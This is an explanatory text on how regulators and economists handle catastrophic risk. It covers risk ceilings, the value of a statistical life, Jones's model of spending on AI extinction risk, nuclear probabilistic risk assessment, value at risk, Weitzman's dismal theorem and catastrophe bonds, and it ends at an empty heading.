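Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, starts by setting upper limits on risk. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, describe three regions of risk. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. An operator may run a risk in the middle region if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE set the boundaries in *Reducing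 Risks, Protecting People*, which extended a framework for nuclear power to other industries in 2001. For one member of the public, a yearly chance of death above one in 10,000 is intolerable, and a chance below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

HSE also proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. It based this figure on the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, whose danger it judged to be about the most that people would tolerate.

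HSE gave no figure for a million deaths. One way to get one is to assume that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the death toll:

*permitted yearly frequency of N deaths = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ N)*

The limit for an accident that kills a million people is then once in 100 million years. Even if the reassuring theory is true, such an accident at the facility is 100 times as likely as the limit allows, so the regulator refuses the licence without deciding which theory to believe.

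Safety engineers usually draw such limits on a *frequency–fatality curve*. For each number of deaths N, the curve shows the expected frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a chemical plant has an accident that kills ten people once in 2,000 years and another that kills 100 once in 4,000 years. Both accidents count towards the frequency of ten or more deaths, which is about once in 1,300 years. The proportional limit for ten deaths is once in 1,000 years, so the plant passes. At 100 deaths the limit is once in 10,000 years, and the plant fails. The operator therefore has to reduce the risk from the larger accident, even though the smaller one happens twice as often.

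The slope of the limit shows how much worse the regulator considers deaths that happen together. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, a consultancy's guide, says that society tends to worry more about many deaths in one event than about the same number spread out. The proportional line doesn't reflect that worry, because it allows the same one-hundredth of an expected death a year for an accident of any size. Dutch planners have used a steeper guideline that requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times rarer. Extended to a million deaths, it would permit one accident in a million billion years, far longer than the age of the universe. Nobody designed either line for accidents of this size, and the extended figures mainly show how much the permitted frequency depends on the slope.

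American nuclear regulators chose to limit each person's risk. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a nearby resident's risk of dying in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents. A matching goal covers deaths from cancer. Americans' chance of dying in other accidents was then about one in 2,000 a year, so the first goal comes to about one in two million a year. The goal is the same for a plant beside a city as for one beside a village, although an accident near the city would kill far more people.

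The table applies these tests to the facility, on the assumption that the million people who would die are those who live around it.

| Test | What it allows | Both theories averaged (1 in 2,000 a year) | Reassuring theory only (1 in 1,000,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million per expected death | A cost of up to $20 billion a year | Grant, cost is $5 billion | Grant, cost is $10 million |
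| HSE limit for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | Refuse | Tolerable |
| US nuclear safety goal | About 1 in 2 million a year | Misses the goal by a factor of 1,000 | Misses the goal by a factor of two |
| HSE's 50-death limit, extended in proportion | 1 in 100 million a year | Refuse | Refuse |

A ceiling also puts an implicit price on preventing a death. If the reassuring theory is true, the regulator gives up $20 billion a year to avoid one expected death a year, which is 2,000 times what she would pay at the usual rate. She could probably prevent far more deaths by spending that money on roads or hospitals. Supporters of the ceiling can answer that she refuses the licence because a million people might die together, and that the expected number of deaths is the wrong measure. But they then have to justify setting the ceiling at one in 100 million, and they can't do that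 by pointing to a plant on the Thames in the 1970s.

Regulators also apply their ceilings less strictly than the arithmetic implies. Burnup and Smith note that HSE sets clear boundaries for individual risk but gives only guidance for accidents with many victims. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, says that HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in risks that are "purely societally based". Operators should make cheap improvements voluntarily, and larger ones may come when old equipment wears out. The American goals likewise guide policy, and a plant doesn't lose its licence for missing them. For risks below its ceilings, HSE also compares the costs and benefits of safety measures, and in 2001 it valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the British system combines ceilings with a price.

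### Where the price stops working

A value of $10 million per life comes from people's choices about small risks, and it can't simply be scaled up for large ones. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death would, at the same rate, pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk and $5 million to avoid a 50% risk, but few people have $5 million. Her wealth limits what she can pay, but the amount she would *accept* to run the risk may have no upper limit, because money is of little use to her once she is dead. The two amounts should be similar for small risks. For large ones an analyst has to choose between them, which amounts to deciding whether the neighbours have a right to be safe or the company has a right to operate.

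The risk from the facility is already near the limit of what the evidence covers. Its neighbours face an average yearly chance of death of one in 2,000, about 15 times that of a typical American worker, and the price implies that each would pay $5,000 a year to avoid it. If the alarming theory were true, the chance would be one in 100 and the implied payment would be $100,000 a year, more than most of them earn.

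Adding up what individuals would pay for their own safety also leaves out part of the harm from shared risks. A worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job is thinking about her own death, and she can assume that her family and town will still be there. An accident that kills everyone in a city destroys what would otherwise soften the loss, such as relatives who could raise orphans.

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found another problem with adding up in "Averting Catastrophes" (2015). Suppose a society would give up 60% of its income to prevent one catastrophe and the same to prevent another. It can't give up 120% to prevent both. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but paying for one leaves the society poorer and changes what the other is worth. Analysts can ignore this effect for a small project such as a road barrier, but not when several threats each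 endanger a large part of the economy.

Extinction differs from all of these because nobody recovers. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, sets out the difference in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). Economists commonly measure the value of the future by adding up people's wellbeing in each year and giving later years less weight. Leigh includes a survival term *S*, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards:

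*value of the future = sum over all years of (discount × wellbeing × S)*

In a war or a depression, wellbeing falls for some years and then recovers, but extinction sets *S* to zero in every later year. The value of a statistical life leaves out most of that loss because it covers only people who are alive to pay for safety. By that measure, extinction is about 8,000 times as bad as the facility's accident.

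Whether it is a mistake to count only the eight billion deaths depends on a dispute in ethics. On a strict *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist lose nothing, so the count is roughly complete. On the *total view*, the good lives that would have followed also count, and they might outnumber the living many times over. Leigh finds it hard to believe that those lives have no value.

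Even someone who accepts the total view can give future people almost no weight by discounting their lives. At 5% a year, one life today counts as much as about 39 billion lives 500 years from now, but at 1% it counts as much as only about 145. Leigh points out that the 5% rate would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of everyone now alive. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and their descendants will probably be richer, but those reasons don't show that a death matters less because it happens later.

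### Jones's calculation for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the standard value of a statistical life to the risk of human extinction. American agencies commonly set that value at $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000). Jones also points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

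In his model, a typical person decides how much of her income to consume and how much to spend on making AI safer. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Jones shows that the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies:

*s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Multiplying deliberately low figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life gives 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of GDP each year would be worthwhile.

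In the full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones also uses a lower value of life, because a 40-year-old will have about 30 years left, rather than 40, when the danger arrives. After discounting, her life is worth about 120 years of consumption. A 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 1.2 years of consumption, and since only half the risk is removable, she would pay at most 0.6 of a year's income to remove that half. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave an extinction risk of 0.67%.

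| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The extinction risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States. But in a third of the runs it was zero. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share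 of runs in which the best amount was zero fell to about 13%.

The zeros come from cases where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, even the first dollar spent on safety would be worth less than a dollar spent on consumption, so optimal spending in the model would be zero. AI experts disagree about the risk by far more than a factor of ten, so the calculation is of little use to someone who doesn't already think it is around 1%. Jones chose that figure as a cautious benchmark. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but those answers are opinions about an event with no precedent.

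The effectiveness figures have even less evidence behind them. Nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the danger from AI, and much of the money might go to work that doesn't help. The 8.1% is an average over runs in which the person knows the true values and picks the best spending for them, so it isn't the best choice for somebody who doesn't know which run she is in.

The model also leaves out the decision a regulator would usually face, which is whether to allow the technology, because it assumes that companies will build it whatever she does. Jones considered that decision in an earlier paper, "The AI Dilemma" (2024), where AI might raise growth to 10% a year or kill everyone. He found that if AI also lowered ordinary death rates, people might sensibly accept a fairly large chance of extinction, because the high value of life that justifies heavy spending on safety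 also makes a technology that prolongs life very attractive. Jones's newer result is a good argument against the idea that only people who care about the distant future have reason to spend heavily on AI safety, but it gives much weaker support for spending any particular share of GDP.

### The moral objections and the replies

Some critics think that decisions about other people's lives shouldn't be based on prices, even accurate ones. Hansson objects that adding up costs and benefits hides who bears them. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), he starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. Since almost everything people do puts somebody at slight risk, he allows this right to be overridden, but only if the risk is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that also benefits the person exposed. Driving can meet this test, because most people endangered by other people's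 cars also benefit from being able to travel.

The facility probably fails it, because its neighbours bear all the danger while the $20 billion may go to shareholders and taxpayers elsewhere. Cost-benefit analysis approves the licence because the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. They could pay each of the million neighbours $5,000 a year, the value of the risk at the usual price, and keep $15 billion. If the company did pay, and the neighbours were free to refuse, much of Hansson's objection would lose its force. However, children can't consent, and one household's refusal could stop the whole project.

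The economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling argue more broadly in "Pricing the Priceless" (2002) that life and health are not commodities, even when deaths are called "statistical", since real people die when the risk comes about. They also distrust the wage evidence, because a worker with no better offer hasn't revealed what safety is worth to her. Poor people can pay less for safety, so an analyst who applied the method consistently would value their lives at less. American agencies mostly avoid this by using one figure for everybody, but they have sometimes considered different values for different groups. In 2003 the EPA dropped an alternative calculation that valued people over 70 at 37% less than younger adults, after an outcry over what critics called the "senior death discount".

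Sunstein, who also made the paralysis objection to strong precaution, replies that agencies price risks, not lives. If people would pay at most $80 to remove a small risk from their drinking water, a rule that removes it and adds $100 to their water bills makes them worse off by their own judgement. If they are poor, he argues, the right response is to give them money, which they can spend as they like. This is convincing when the people protected also pay for the protection. Sunstein accepts that it is less convincing when somebody else pays, and that people may have rights against some risks regardless of what they would pay to avoid them. The facility is that kind of case, since its neighbours aren't buying safety for themselves and somebody else wants to make their lives more dangerous.

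The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who has produced many of the wage studies, argues for an explicit price by pointing to what agencies do without one. His main example is a rule of the early 1980s that required employers to label dangerous chemicals. OSHA had thought it improper to value lives, so it counted only the lost earnings and medical costs from each death. The rule's costs exceeded its benefits on those figures, and the White House budget office rejected it. Viscusi redid the analysis with the value of a statistical life, which was about ten times higher. The benefits then exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration let the rule go ahead.

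This is strong evidence that not putting a price on lives can, in practice, mean giving them a low value. It doesn't answer Hansson's objection, because the labels protected workers and put nobody in danger. Pricing lives seems most defensible for choosing among safety measures that the people at risk would want anyway. It is much harder to defend as a reason to expose a million people to a danger they have not accepted.

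### What the EPA changed in 2026

For decades the EPA estimated how many premature deaths each major air pollution rule would prevent, multiplied that number by the value of a statistical life, and published the result beside the rule's cost. When it tightened the standard for fine particles in 2024, it predicted that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring net health benefits of up to $46 billion. In January 2026, the EPA announced in its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines that it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing fine particles and ozone (EPA 2026). It said it would keep counting tons of pollution until it was confident enough in its models to put a value on the effects.

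The EPA's main reason was that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It criticised a shortcut that assigns the same average harm to every ton of pollution, although a ton released near a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert. It also thought the effects were less certain where the air already meets national standards. It plans to investigate whether to treat harm from pollution below those standards separately, and to seek peer review of any new method.

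The criticism of the shortcut is reasonable, but it is a better reason to widen the range of estimates than to omit them. Resources for the Future replies that the EPA had published such ranges for decades, and that expert reviews have mostly found no level of fine particles below which deaths stop. It also objects that the agency treated costs differently, writing only six lines about how uncertain they were. In the turbine analysis, the EPA estimated that the rule would save industry $33.8 million to $87.0 million by 2032. It described the illnesses the pollutants cause but gave no number of cases.

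Headlines saying that the EPA now valued a life at zero dollars overstated the change in law. The law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that courts don't enforce the executive orders that have required cost-benefit comparisons since Reagan. Most Clean Air Act standards depend on health or available technology, so the EPA can't lawfully weaken them just because it has stopped pricing deaths. An agency spokesperson quoted in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting air pollution rules* said that not monetising a health effect "DOES NOT equal not considering" it.

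The practice has since spread, however. In February 2026 the EPA repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. According to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*, the agency listed heart attacks, strokes and lung cancer among the effects of fine particles in its analysis but "did not quantify or monetize" any of them. This goes beyond the concern with money values stated in the January announcement, because the analysis also omits the number of deaths. An opinion article, Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul our air* (2026), reports the same omission in rules on vehicles and wood products.

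Courts may still object. National Law Review's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) points out that an agency acts unlawfully if it ignores an important part of a problem, and judges may ask why the EPA counted industry's savings but left out health effects it knows how to estimate. Environmental groups and several states challenged the mercury repeal in March, but by late June the D.C. Circuit had received no significant arguments on the merits.

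Outside researchers have begun to supply the missing numbers. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that completed and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant rollback, it values the lost health benefits at more than twice the savings the EPA claims. These figures depend on forecasts of electricity demand and car sales over more than 20 years, so the true toll could be much lower or higher. But readers of an analysis that omits deaths can't tell from it whether to expect ten or tens of thousands.

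## Measuring and insuring extreme losses when probabilities are doubtful

A price per death helps a regulator only if she knows roughly how many deaths to expect. She can't count past cases of an accident that has never happened, so engineers and financial analysts have found other ways to estimate the number. If the estimate looks good enough, an insurer or investor may agree to bear part of the loss. Both estimating and insuring usually assume that things go wrong independently, and that assumption has failed badly in reactors, banks and insurance markets.

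### Event trees and fault trees

*Probabilistic risk assessment* works out the chance of an accident from the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the best-known early example, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the NRC's predecessor recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chances and consequences of a major accident. There was little experience to draw on, because American reactors of the usual type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) and none had melted down.

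The team drew two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

An analyst can calculate a figure for how often a meltdown will occur using data only on pipes, pumps and valves. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and emergency cooling then fails if two pumps both break down or an operator has left a valve shut. Each pump fails one time in 100, so both fail together one time in 10,000. The valve is shut one time in 1,000. Emergency cooling therefore fails about 11 times in 10,000, and a burst pipe leads to a meltdown about once in 900,000 years.

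The figure for the pumps holds only if they fail for separate reasons. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also stops the other pump, such as a flood, both fail about one time in 1,000, ten times as often as before. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Raju (2014) gives a real case in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and in 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together roughly once in 100 billion years.

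The two theories about the hypothetical facility might differ on whether its safety barriers fail independently. Raju cites a 1966 claim by General Electric that its reactors had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophic failure, because three subsystems would each fail only once in 100 years. If the facility has three such barriers, the yearly chance of an accident is one in a million if they fail independently, as in the reassuring theory, but one in 100 if the same event always defeats all three, as in the alarming theory. Even with excellent data on each barrier separately, the experts wouldn't know which theory is right.

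### Rasmussen's estimate and the accident record

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Their executive summary said that 100 reactors together had about the same chance as meteors of killing 1,000 or more Americans in a year, roughly one in a million. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later cancers.

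Critics objected, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had handled common-cause failures poorly, which would make the estimates too low, but had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which would make them too high. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team thought. Analysts can't include every route to an accident, so at best they can give good reasons to think the missing ones matter little.

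In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. In a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979), the Commission said it did not regard the overall risk figure "as reliable", although it still supported wider use of the method. Even some defenders of the study agreed that Rasmussen had overstated his precision. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that his average was probably 12 times too high, but that his error bars were 13 times too small.

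Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted because a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting this result. The study was therefore more useful for showing where reactors were weak than for measuring the total danger.

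Later researchers have compared such estimates with the record of accidents worldwide. Raju counts eight commercial reactors, three of them at Fukushima, that suffered serious core damage in about 15,200 reactor-years up to 2012. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) use a stricter definition and count five. Rose and Sweeting (2016) used other lists of accidents. For comparison, the NRC has collected the estimates that American operators derive from their own models.

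| Source of estimate | Chance of core damage or meltdown per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Rasmussen's team in 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| World record, Raju | 1 in 1,900 |
| World record, Wheatley and colleagues | 1 in 3,000 |
| World record, Rose and Sweeting | 1 in 3,700 |
| Models of current American plants, NRC | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250,000 |
| Manufacturers' figures for three newer designs, Raju | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million |

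Raju concludes that the record rules out the manufacturers' figures with near certainty, even if safety has improved a good deal over time. But most of the reactors in the record are older designs, so his conclusion depends on how much improvement one thinks possible. Rasmussen's figure implies less than one meltdown in 15,000 reactor-years, and the world has had at least five. However, he studied only American water-cooled reactors, which have had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. The NRC calculates that this single accident is compatible with any rate from about one in 100,000 to one in 1,250 reactor-years, so the American record alone can't refute his figure.

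The NRC gives worldwide averages little weight because they treat all reactors as identical and ignore the changes operators made after each accident. Near misses provide more data. Wheatley and colleagues looked at events that would have damaged a core if something else had also gone wrong, and found that the risk at American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level that supports the current models. They also report that the NRC's models had not included about 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning in the worldwide record. *Reactors have probably become safer, but nobody can say by how much with the precision that the manufacturers' figures suggest.*

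A regulator can tolerate a good deal of this doubt if it doesn't change her decision. At the usual price per death, she grants the facility its licence unless her credence in the alarming theory exceeds 20%. She therefore doesn't need an exact figure, only good reason to think that it is below that threshold. That is easier to judge, but if the theories differ over common causes, it is also the kind of question on which engineers have been overconfident.

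### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have far more data than reactor engineers, because they record gains or losses every day. They use this data to calculate *value at risk*, the loss they have a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. If a bank's one-day value at risk at 99% is $50 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the cases beyond the cut-off, which in this example are the worst 1% of days.

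Applied to the facility's deaths over a year, the two measures give very different results:

| Cut-off | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 deaths | About 50,000 deaths |
| 99.9% | 0 deaths | About 500,000 deaths |
| 99.99% | 1 million deaths | 1 million deaths |

The accident has a yearly chance of about one in 2,000, so it lies beyond the first two cut-offs and the value at risk is zero at both. It would still be zero if the accident killed everyone on Earth. Expected shortfall at 99% is the average loss over the worst 1% of years. One in 20 of those years has an accident that kills a million people and the rest have none, so the average is 50,000 deaths.

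Value at risk can also conceal danger when a regulator adds up the values for several activities. If she licenses three of these facilities, the chance of at least one accident is about one in 670 a year. At 99.9%, the value at risk is zero for each facility separately but a million deaths for the three together. Expected shortfall doesn't have this fault. But for a single facility, expected shortfall at 99% is just 100 times the expected number of deaths, and it depends just as heavily on the experts' credence. It is 100 deaths if the reassuring theory is true and a million if the alarming theory is.

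Since 1996 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors set common standards, had let banks use value at risk to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. The financial crisis exposed weaknesses in this approach. Many banks had based their models on data from calm years. Investments that had seemed unconnected fell together when investors rushed to sell, and some became impossible to sell at all. The Swiss bank UBS reported losses above its one-day value at risk on 29 days in 2007, although a 99% measure should be exceeded on only two or three days a year.

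In 2009 the Committee told banks to add a second calculation based on a year of severe financial stress. In 2016 it replaced value at risk with expected shortfall at 97.5% for setting this capital, and required banks to assume that some investments would take longer to sell. The new measure is almost the same as the old one at 99% if losses follow a bell curve, but higher if extreme losses are more common than that, so it corrects for a danger the old measure missed. It still can't account for a crisis unlike any in the data. The EU and Britain have postponed the new trading rules more than once.

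Another reform, which relies less on prediction, now requires banks to hold capital worth at least 3% of their total exposures, however safe those exposures look in their models. This is close to a precautionary limit, and it exists partly because supervisors stopped trusting models to capture every risk. Capital protects a bank because it can replace lost money, but the facility's owner can hold no similar reserve against a million deaths.

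### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected shortfall is useful only if the average of the worst cases is a finite number. In "On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change" (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that it may not be. His *dismal theorem* has four steps:

1. **Uncertain spread.** Scientists have limited evidence about how much a given rise in carbon dioxide will warm the planet. They must therefore estimate how widely the possible outcomes are spread, as well as the average.
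2. **Fat-tailed forecast.** A *fat tail* is a distribution in which extreme losses stay likely enough to dominate the average. If outcomes follow a bell curve whose spread is known, one that is five standard deviations worse than average has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. If an analyst has to estimate the average and the spread from only five observations, the chance rises to about one in 200.
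3. **Steep loss of utility.** Losing half her income hurts a poor person more than a rich one. In a common formula for this, each further halving of consumption does twice as much harm as the one before.
4. **Unbounded expected loss.** The analyst multiplies each harm by its chance and adds up the results. If the harms grow at least as fast as the chances shrink, the total has no limit.

Suppose a society has a one in 100 chance of losing 90% of its consumption, a one in 1,000 chance of losing 99%, a one in 10,000 chance of losing 99.9%, and so on. Under the formula in step 3 the harms are 9, 99 and 999, so:

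*expected loss = (9 ÷ 100) + (99 ÷ 1,000) + (999 ÷ 10,000) + …*

Every term adds about 0.1, so the sum grows without limit. If each loss were 100 times less likely than the one before, the total would settle at about 0.1. In Weitzman's forecast, the probabilities fall more slowly than in the first case, so the later terms get larger.

Weitzman accepted that the worst possible loss must have some limit, but pointed out that the amount society should spend on the climate then depends mostly on where the analyst sets that limit, which nobody has evidence for. He was criticizing economists' confidence in their calculations of the best climate policy, not arguing that society should spend everything it has.

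William Nordhaus, whose climate model was the best known of those calculations, replied that the theorem requires both a very fat tail and a formula in which harm has no upper limit. A society that valued losses this way would pay almost anything to reduce the tiny chance of a devastating asteroid strike, and no society does. When he ran his model with pessimistic settings, it produced a catastrophe only if the climate was very sensitive, damage rose steeply and governments failed to respond.

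Antony Millner, another economist, examined such replies in "On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks" (2013). He found denying the fat tail unconvincing, because Weitzman's setup can be extended to meet that objection. The objection to the formula for harm works better. If the harm of a catastrophe has a maximum, the expected loss is finite, but somebody must decide how bad that maximum is, which is partly an ethical question. Millner also noted that the usual formulas fit a catastrophe poorly because they keep the population fixed, even though many people would die. He proposed a formula that allows for changes in population, which gives catastrophes less influence on the result.

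The replies deal with the infinite loss, but not with Weitzman's point that the answer may depend on an assumption nobody can test. The facility example avoids this problem only because it fixes the death toll at a million. A regulator considering a technology that might threaten all of humanity would have no such fixed maximum.

### Several catastrophes and one budget

Even finite losses are a problem when a society faces several possible catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck found that a society willing to give up 60% of its income to prevent one catastrophe can't also give up 60% to prevent another. They calculated how much it should give up using a model in which the benefits of preventing different catastrophes add up in terms of wellbeing, while the costs compound because each project takes a share of the income left after the others.

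At one common setting for risk aversion, a society that would pay 60% of its income to prevent either of two catastrophes would pay 75% to prevent both. If each project costs 50% of income, either is worthwhile alone. But paying for both leaves only a quarter of the original income, because the second project takes half of what remains after the first. The society would then have paid 75%, the most it was willing to pay to prevent both, and would be no better off than if it had done nothing. It should therefore prevent one catastrophe and live with the other, even though each project passes a cost-benefit test when assessed separately.

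This makes it risky to assess large threats one at a time, as governments mostly do. It also limits what anyone can conclude from a very high willingness to pay for protection against a single danger such as climate change or AI. However, the rule works only if analysts can estimate each benefit, and it couldn't rank several threats that all had unlimited expected losses.

### Deciding with a range of probabilities

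Some rules don't require a single probability. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one in 1989, which looks at every probability the decision-maker considers reasonable and picks the option whose worst expected result is best. For the facility, the answer depends on how wide a range of credence the regulator allows for the alarming theory:

| Range of credence | Highest expected cost of deaths per year | Decision |
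|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | $10 billion | Grant |
| 1% to 25% | $25 billion | Refuse |
| 0% to 100% | $100 billion | Refuse |

The rule is more moderate than maximin, which would refuse the licence in all three cases. But the company will argue for a narrow range and its opponents for a wide one. If the regulator must take seriously every theory that a competent expert defends, as the German court required for reactors, she may end up with the widest range and refuse the licence.

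A gentler rule keeps the 5% but gives extra weight to theories under which the project turns out badly. The licence is worth almost $20 billion a year if the reassuring theory is true and loses $80 billion a year if the alarming theory is true. Using the experts' credences, the expected gain is about $15 billion a year. The regulator refuses only if she counts the loss nearly five times as heavily as the gain. This rule lets her express distrust of the 5% without ignoring it, but she cannot determine from evidence how much distrust is right.

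Analysts at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere have developed *robust decision making*, in which they test each option under many assumptions without first agreeing on probabilities. They find the conditions in which the option fails and look for changes that would prevent the failure. For the facility, they would report that the licence fails if the alarming theory has more than a 20% chance of being true, then look for another design. If a containment building costing $3 billion a year would prevent the accident on either theory, the licence is worth $17 billion a year whichever theory is true. The regulator would slightly regret the expense if the reassuring theory is true, but be very glad of it otherwise. This seems the most useful of the three rules when such an option exists. If none does, she still has to decide how much weight the alarming theory deserves.

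### Passing the loss to insurers and investors

A regulator who can't determine the probability of a disaster might require the company to buy insurance and leave insurers to judge the danger. Etzion, Kypraios and Forgues (2019), in *Employing Finance in Pursuit of the Sustainable Development Goals*, explain that a flood or forest fire can bankrupt an ordinary insurer because it affects a whole region at once. Insurers therefore buy cover from *reinsurers*, larger companies that spread the risk over many places and kinds of disaster.

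The facility is a poor fit for either. At the usual price, a million deaths cost $10 trillion, about 17 times the global reinsurance market in 2017. The premium is also hard to set. A fair premium is $10 million a year if the reassuring theory is true and $100 billion if the alarming theory is. An insurer who charges the weighted average of $5 billion will probably make an enormous profit, but might be charging a twentieth of what it needs. Insuring 100 such facilities wouldn't spread that risk, because the same theory is true of all of them.

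*Catastrophe bonds* bring in money from outside the insurance industry. An insurer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The investors receive interest, paid partly from the insurer's premiums. If a specified catastrophe happens before the bond expires, the insurer takes some or all of the investors' money. The condition might be an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 in a certain area, or insurance claims above $2 billion. Investors like these bonds because earthquakes don't depend on the stock market.

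Etzion and colleagues studied 612 layers of such bonds, each with its own level of risk, issued up to March 2016. Investors lost money on only ten, and four of those losses came from the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers rather than a natural disaster. The bonds were meant to be independent of the financial system, but their money was held in assets that depended on it. The industry has since moved to safer assets, such as US Treasury bills.

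The remaining six losses were fewer than the models behind the bonds had predicted, and the study found those models no more accurate than guesswork. The models may still have been right, because a few more large hurricanes would have changed the result. The investors did well partly because they were paid to take on a risk that nobody could measure accurately.

In *Insuring climate change*, Johnson (2011) uses hurricane reinsurance to dispute Ulrich Beck's view that the new catastrophic risks are uninsurable. Reinsurers can raise their prices every year, exclude a danger from general policies and sell cover for it separately. But this flexibility may not help the people at risk. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, insurers along the southern coasts of the United States raised prices sharply and cancelled policies, and hundreds of thousands of homeowners had to turn to state-run insurers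 of last resort.

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, alongside similar contracts, to raise money quickly for poor countries in an outbreak. The conditions for payment were strict because investors did not want to pay for small outbreaks. At least 12 weeks had to pass, deaths had to reach set numbers in more than one country, and case numbers had to be still rising. The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few of the deaths were in a second country.

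Covid-19 met the conditions only in April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. The scheme then paid about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The money came too late to help contain the virus. A trigger that protects investors from false alarms can easily delay payment past the time when the money would be most useful. Later that year, the World Bank dropped its plan for a second issue.

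### The cap on nuclear liability

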